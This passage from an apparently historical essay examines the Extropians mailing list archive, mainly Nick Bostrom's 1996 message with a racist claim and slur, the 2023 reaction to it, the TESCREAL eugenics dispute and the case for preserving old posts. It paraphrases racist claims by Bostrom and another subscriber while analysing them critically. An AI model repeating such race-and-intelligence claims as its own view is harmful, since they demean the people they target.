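Members remember some facts that they never posted. Yudkowsky recalled that he had been reluctant to say he was not ready to write code, partly because he would lose status among other AI researchers. Few people would have posted such a thing at the time. The archive shows that in December 1998 Bostrom planned a paper on control, but he is the person to ask whether he began a draft, who read it, and how much of it went into his 2003 paper. Members' memories matter even more for the years before July 1996, because so few messages from that period are available to check them against.

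Asking about a remembered event is usually more useful than asking about a year. Yudkowsky's memory of Atkins can be tested because he tied it to the founding of an organisation, and the idea turns out to be older than that event. An answer of "around 2000" would have been too vague to disprove in this way. Interviewing people before showing them their old posts also helps. Once they have read the posts, their answers are no longer independent evidence, but they may then be able to explain who else was in the conversation and what they discussed in private. An interviewer should record the answers given before and after, and note which posts the person read in between.

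## Old posts read outside their setting

On 9 January 2023 Nick Bostrom, by then a well-known philosopher at Oxford, republished on his website a message he had sent to the Extropians list in August 1996, when he was a 23-year-old student in London. It contained a racist claim and a racial slur. In *Apology for an Old Email* (2023) he wrote that somebody had been digging through the archive for embarrassing material, and that he wanted to release the worst of his posts himself before anyone used them in a smear campaign. Critics have since cited the message as evidence of where the AI risk movement's values come from.

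### The thread of August 1996

Émile Torres, a philosopher and former longtermist, had found the message in 2022 while writing about links between eugenics and longtermism, the view that shaping the far future is a moral priority. In Truthdig's *Nick Bostrom, Longtermism, and the Eternal Return of Eugenics* (2023), Torres described writing to everyone in the thread to ask whether the message was genuine. One person confirmed that it was. Torres also asked Anders Sandberg, who apparently warned Bostrom.

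Bostrom accurately told his readers that the thread was about offensive content and offensive ways of communicating. It grew out of a public debate on HotWired, an online magazine, where a subscriber, David Musick, had posted something provocative. On 20 August, in a message in McFadzean's archive, Max More complained that Musick's manner would make readers put up mental barriers, and that people were calling the Extropians a cult again. The next day Musick admitted that he had meant to offend, and said he had planned to follow up with some very nice posts. In *Offending People's Minds*, Musick (1996) then argued for stating ideas bluntly without insulting anyone.

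Bostrom replied that he liked blunt statements, and liked them more the more repugnant they were, provided they were logically correct. His example was a crude sentence asserting that black people are less intelligent than white people, which he said he liked and thought was true. He explained that he meant a difference in average IQ and might be wrong about the facts, but that he did not dislike black people or think it fair to treat them badly. The slur came in a second sentence, his version of what most people would hear in the first. He ended by warning Musick that such talk might work badly with people outside the list and could harm Musick personally.

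The setting therefore explains the slur better than it explains the claim about intelligence. Bostrom put the slur into a sentence he said he did not mean, but he stated the claim as his own view. In 2023 he wrote that the message did not accurately represent his views "then or now", which is hard to reconcile with his statement at the time that he thought the claim was true.

He also wrote in 2023 that he had apologised within 24 hours. To check this, a historian first has to correct the message's date. The archive dates it 15:53 Greenwich time on 24 August, but Sarah Marr replied at 20:44 on 23 August and Fred Moulton at 05:31 the next morning. Bostrom's clock was probably a day fast. If so, he sent the message on the afternoon of the 23rd, and an apology within 24 hours would have arrived by the afternoon of the 24th.

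None of the messages cited here contains one, and he went on arguing for a week. On 25 August Marr quoted him as saying that the word "stupid" might lose its emotional force if people used it as if it had none. In a message dated 26 August, he wrote that he would hate to give up the most expressive part of his language. On 30 August Forste quoted him still explaining the sentence and suggesting that his critics had read it as being about all black people.

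He may still have apologised. These later posts defend the word "stupid" and provocative language in general, but not the slur, so he could have apologised for the slur and kept arguing about the rest. He could also have apologised under another subject line or by private email. Reading every message from 23 to 25 August would show only whether he apologised on the list.

### The reaction in 2023

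Sandberg posted the apology on Twitter. He wrote that the message did not represent the man he had known for 25 years and that it had become significantly more offensive as attitudes changed. People who had been students in the 1990s replied that it would have been just as offensive then.

Subscribers objected at once, mostly to Bostrom's choice of words. Marr replied within about five hours, if Bostrom's clock was a day fast. She thought nobody could use "stupid" objectively, and feared that provocative posts would damage Extropianism as a whole. She later pointed out that gay people had been able to reclaim "queer" because they applied it to themselves. Forste doubted that the benefits of such a project outweighed the drawbacks. Moulton came closest to disputing the claim. He called it a confusing example of a "truth" at best, and suggested that members look for offensive truths about themselves.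 The replies are good evidence that the message caused trouble in 1996, but weaker evidence of what these three people believed about race.

Oxford University said it was investigating and condemned the views in Bostrom's message in the strongest terms, according to The Daily Beast's *Top Oxford Philosopher Nick Bostrom Admits Writing ‘Disgusting’ N-Word Mass Email* (2023). "Mass email" is technically right, because every subscriber received the message, but it could make a reply in an ongoing argument sound like a mass announcement.

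Effective altruists argued mainly about the apology. The Centre for Effective Altruism condemned Bostrom's words as reprehensible, in a statement quoted in the forum discussion *Nick Bostrom's Apology for an Old Email* (2023). Some participants thought he had behaved reasonably. One noted that he had at least been provocative while arguing against needless provocation. Others could not tell what had changed his mind, or whether he thought the message was wrong or only embarrassing. They were particularly troubled that he left it to experts to debate whether genes contribute to group differences in cognitive ability. His defenders said that people should be free not to take a position on a question. A critic answered that he had given up that freedom by taking a position on this one in 1996.

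Oxford concluded its investigation on 10 August 2023. Bostrom added a passage to his apology in which the university told him that it did not consider him a racist or believe that he held racist views, and that it thought his apology was sincere. Bostrom chose the passage, which contains an ellipsis and does not set out the evidence. It covers his views in 2023 but does not address whether he believed the claim in 1996.

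### What one message can show

Bostrom has acknowledged writing the message, and other subscribers quoted it within a day or so. He addressed it to Musick, but it went to the whole list and into a web archive that McFadzean had announced four weeks earlier. Several members replied critically, and Bostrom defended his wording for about a week.

His settled beliefs are harder to establish. The student says in the message that he enjoys repugnant statements, so he may have exaggerated his confidence, and he admits that he might be wrong. The week of follow-up posts makes it unlikely that the message was a passing joke. To claim that he held the belief for years, a historian would need statements from other years, ideally from settings where he had nothing to gain by being provocative.

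Torres finds it difficult to avoid the conclusion that Bostrom still believes what he wrote in 1996, and cites his later writing as evidence. In a 2002 paper on existential risks, Bostrom listed "dysgenic pressures", the possibility that less intelligent people would have more children and gradually make the species less intelligent. He and Sandberg repeated in 2017 that IQ correlates negatively with fertility in many modern societies, and one of the papers they cited compares the test scores of black and white people.

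That goes further than the evidence. The passages Torres quotes from 2002 and 2017 are about intelligence and fertility, and neither repeats the claim about race. Citing a paper for one correlation does not commit an author to the rest of it. Bostrom's refusal to take a position on genes in 2023 could reflect the old belief, real uncertainty, or a wish to avoid another quarrel. Vice's *Prominent AI Philosopher and ‘Father’ of Longtermism Sent Very Racist Email* (2023) also connected the message with the 2002 paper, but reported that Bostrom had thought the decline might never happen, because the trend might not hold or parents might use genetic engineering.

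Inferring the views of the whole list from one message is harder still. David Thorstad, a philosopher who writes a blog critical of effective altruism, claimed that the Extropians had been involved in a number of explicitly racist and sexist incidents, and that Bostrom could not possibly have been unaware of them. But the list averaged about 50 messages a day, so showing that he knew of a particular message requires evidence that he read it.

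Torres gave two further examples that look different in their original setting. The first is a line at the end of an email den Otter sent in May 1999, expressing a desire to separate the white and black races. Torres quoted it as a racist remark by a subscriber. It was an automatic signature that attributed the words to a speech Abraham Lincoln gave on 17 July 1858. Damien Broderick, another member, called it "sly, evil trolling". Den Otter replied that it was a tongue-in-cheek answer to somebody else's Lincoln signature, and another subscriber had read it as a comment on Lincoln's reputation. A third member listed several possible meanings and remarked that anything in a signature is out of context.

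Torres may still be right about den Otter, who also argued about race in his own words. The following week he called it a myth that racial differences are only a matter of irrelevant exterior features. He then suggested that the small part of any group responsible for its progress had for some reason been marginalised in Africa but not in Europe. One member told him he was scary. He had taken part in a thread called "Racism" as early as August 1997. Those messages are much better evidence of his opinions than a quotation with a disputed purpose.

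The second example comes from a student group called the MIT Extropians, not from the list. In a packet sent to new students, the group claimed that women and underrepresented minorities at MIT were on average less intelligent and ambitious than other students. In April 2001 people were still arguing about the packet on an MIT discussion list, where one participant denied that it was racist or sexist and another replied by describing its contents. In another message, a participant conceded that the group had broken the rules for mailings. The packet is good evidence about some students who called themselves Extropians. To connect it with the list, a historian would have to show that the students who wrote it were subscribers, or that subscribers discussed and approved of it.

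A search for offensive phrases can also return passages whose author meant the opposite. In June 1999 Sandberg wrote a satirical story, "The Transhumanist Racist", in which a speaker at a racists' conference claims to have proved white superiority. The speaker then announces a technology that could make everyone else superior too, and the audience erupts. Hanson quoted some of the speech in a reply, so those lines also appear in the archive under Hanson's name, with only a quotation mark and Sandberg's name to identify them as Sandberg's. Another member thanked Sandberg for raising current and historical racism in the context of transhumanism.

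Silence on the list proves little about what subscribers thought. Broderick said he waited to see whether anybody else would object to the signature before he did, and nearly two weeks passed. Other subscribers may have agreed with den Otter, been disgusted, or never scrolled down to the end of his email.

### The dispute over roots in eugenics

In 2024 Torres and Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who studies the harms of AI, published a paper in the journal First Monday that made a much larger claim. They grouped seven movements under the acronym TESCREAL: transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. According to *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a page by Gebru's research institute, DAIR, their thesis is that much of the drive to build artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most of what people can do) comes from a set of values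 rooted in twentieth-century eugenics.

According to a summary by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, the paper divides modern eugenics into two waves. The first began with Francis Galton in the nineteenth century and tried to control who had children. The second, which includes the Extropians, began in the 1990s, when genetic engineering and other biotechnology seemed to offer ways to improve people directly.

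The argument depends on whether a standard of value survived from one movement to the next, not on Bostrom's message. Torres called the message background and wrote that a single statement should not define a person's career. Eugenicists ranked people by traits such as intelligence and believed that humanity's future depended on producing more of the best. Julian Huxley, who promoted the idea of transhumanism in the 1950s, was president of the British Eugenics Society from 1959 to 1962. The Extropians formed the first organised transhumanist movement, and some of them went on to found or inspire the organisations that study extinction from AI. If those organisations measure the future by how much intelligence it contains, and count a failure to become posthuman as a catastrophe, they have kept the ranking even if they reject the old methods and the racism. Biopolitical Philosophy's *Transhumanism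 is Eugenics for Educated White Liberals* (2023) makes a related case that starts from disability, calling transhumanism a eugenic worldview tied to ableism and faulting the news coverage of Bostrom's message for leaving this out.

Opponents reply that a movement's ancestry does not make it guilty. *Against TESCREALISM* points out that a person with a eugenicist great-great-grandfather would also have an origin in eugenics, and that two movements can share members without sharing a doctrine. Brennan, in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, questions whether the label is informative, since it covers both Yudkowsky, who wants to halt AI research, and the investor Marc Andreessen, who thinks delay will cause deaths. They share some assumptions, including that the future will soon become very strange, but those assumptions are not about race or breeding.

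Some of the replies came from people who had posted on the list. James Hughes, who had shared a transhumanist conference programme there in 2003, wrote *Conspiracy Theories, Left Futurism, and the Attack on TESCREAL* with Eli Sennesh, answering the critics from a left-wing position. In the forum discussion of their essay, one reader agreed that Torres and Gebru sometimes say false or misleading things, but thought it was more worthwhile to work on the problems in the movement's own moral theories than to get upset about its press coverage.

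Bostrom wrote in his apology that he did not support eugenics "as the term is commonly understood", and he recalled the atrocities committed in its name. He favoured wide parental choice about genetic screening, including some uses that count as enhancement. Torres quotes an earlier statement, written mostly by Bostrom, in which the World Transhumanist Association condemned the coercion in the old eugenics programmes and strongly rejected their assumptions about race and class.

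Much of the disagreement is therefore about what "eugenics" means. If it includes any attempt to influence inherited traits, transhumanism is eugenic almost by definition, but so is the embryo screening that many fertility clinics already offer. If it requires coercion or racial hierarchy, critics need evidence that the later movement accepted one or the other, and a shared connection to Huxley is not enough. Torres says Huxley himself came to believe eugenicists should reject racism.

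The other difficulty is connecting transhumanist values to arguments about AI risk. On 3 September 1996, eleven days after he probably sent the offensive message, Bostrom posted an argument about a malicious AI. It had no premise about differences between human groups, and it would be just as strong if he had never written the earlier message. I. J. Good had made the central case for caution without the Extropians.

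But Gebru and Torres are mainly explaining why people want to build such machines, and the archive contains better evidence on that question than the posts about race. In 1996 Bostrom suggested that people should perhaps accept annihilation if every sufficiently intelligent being thought it best, and Yudkowsky did not mind people becoming spare atoms if their lives had no objective meaning. Both men were prepared to let a more intelligent mind decide whether humanity should survive, which a critic could reasonably call an extreme form of ranking minds. By December 1998, however, Bostrom was defending human survival even if it meant some moral sacrifice, and Yudkowsky later abandoned his view too. Concern about AI risk grew partly out of rejecting the idea that greater intelligence brings the right to decide.

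### Forgetting the posts or keeping them

Bostrom thought it would probably have been best if the old messages, other people's as well as his own, had been "buried and forgotten". He argued that the list had served its purpose, because people had developed the good ideas elsewhere and written them up more readably, and that the rest deserved to be forgotten.

The concern about reading old posts outside their setting has some merit. Members wrote quickly, for people they knew only slightly, at a time when few could have imagined a stranger searching everything they had ever posted. The list's earlier privacy rule reflected a wish to speak freely. An embarrassing message can now do more harm than it did when it was new. Some of Bostrom's defenders thought that spreading his 1996 message in 2023 had upset far more people than sending it had.

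But finished papers are a poor substitute for the archive. They seldom record who first raised an objection, which arguments their authors abandoned, or how much those authors owed to people who never published. Clemmensen's remark about an AI destroying humanity as a side effect is a good example. Yudkowsky was furious in 1999 when he thought the early posts were gone, and Hal Finney wanted to save what was left. In the 2023 discussion, a critic of Bostrom objected on moral grounds that wishing the message had stayed buried was blaming the messenger.

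Bostrom's preference would mean removing the messages, or at least hiding them from search engines. Removing only his own would achieve little, since Marr, Moulton and Forste quoted him in theirs. Deleting the replies as well would take away other people's words, including their objections. Removal would also hurt the people it was supposed to protect, because once a quotation has spread, hiding its source mostly prevents people from checking it. The thread is the best evidence that Bostrom was discussing offensive styles of communication, and readers can find out that den Otter's line came from Lincoln only by opening the old messages.

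If the archive is a historical record, the full text should stay available, with replies, headers and signatures. Kane's interface, described in *An interactive version of the extropians mailing list*, makes the decision about access more pressing because it can gather everything one person wrote. This is equally useful for finding a damaging sentence and for checking whether it was typical. An archive could reasonably keep its pages out of general search engines but let readers search on the site, so that an employer looking up a subscriber would not first find their worst post from 1996.

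A historian can paraphrase a slur in an archived message instead of quoting it, and give the sender, date and subject so that readers who need the exact words can find them. For Bostrom's message, the citation should say that the archive dates it 24 August 1996 but he probably sent it on the 23rd. When the wording is in dispute, as with den Otter's signature, it is better to quote the whole line with its attribution and the author's explanation. Subscribers who never became public figures can usually go unnamed unless the argument depends on who they were.
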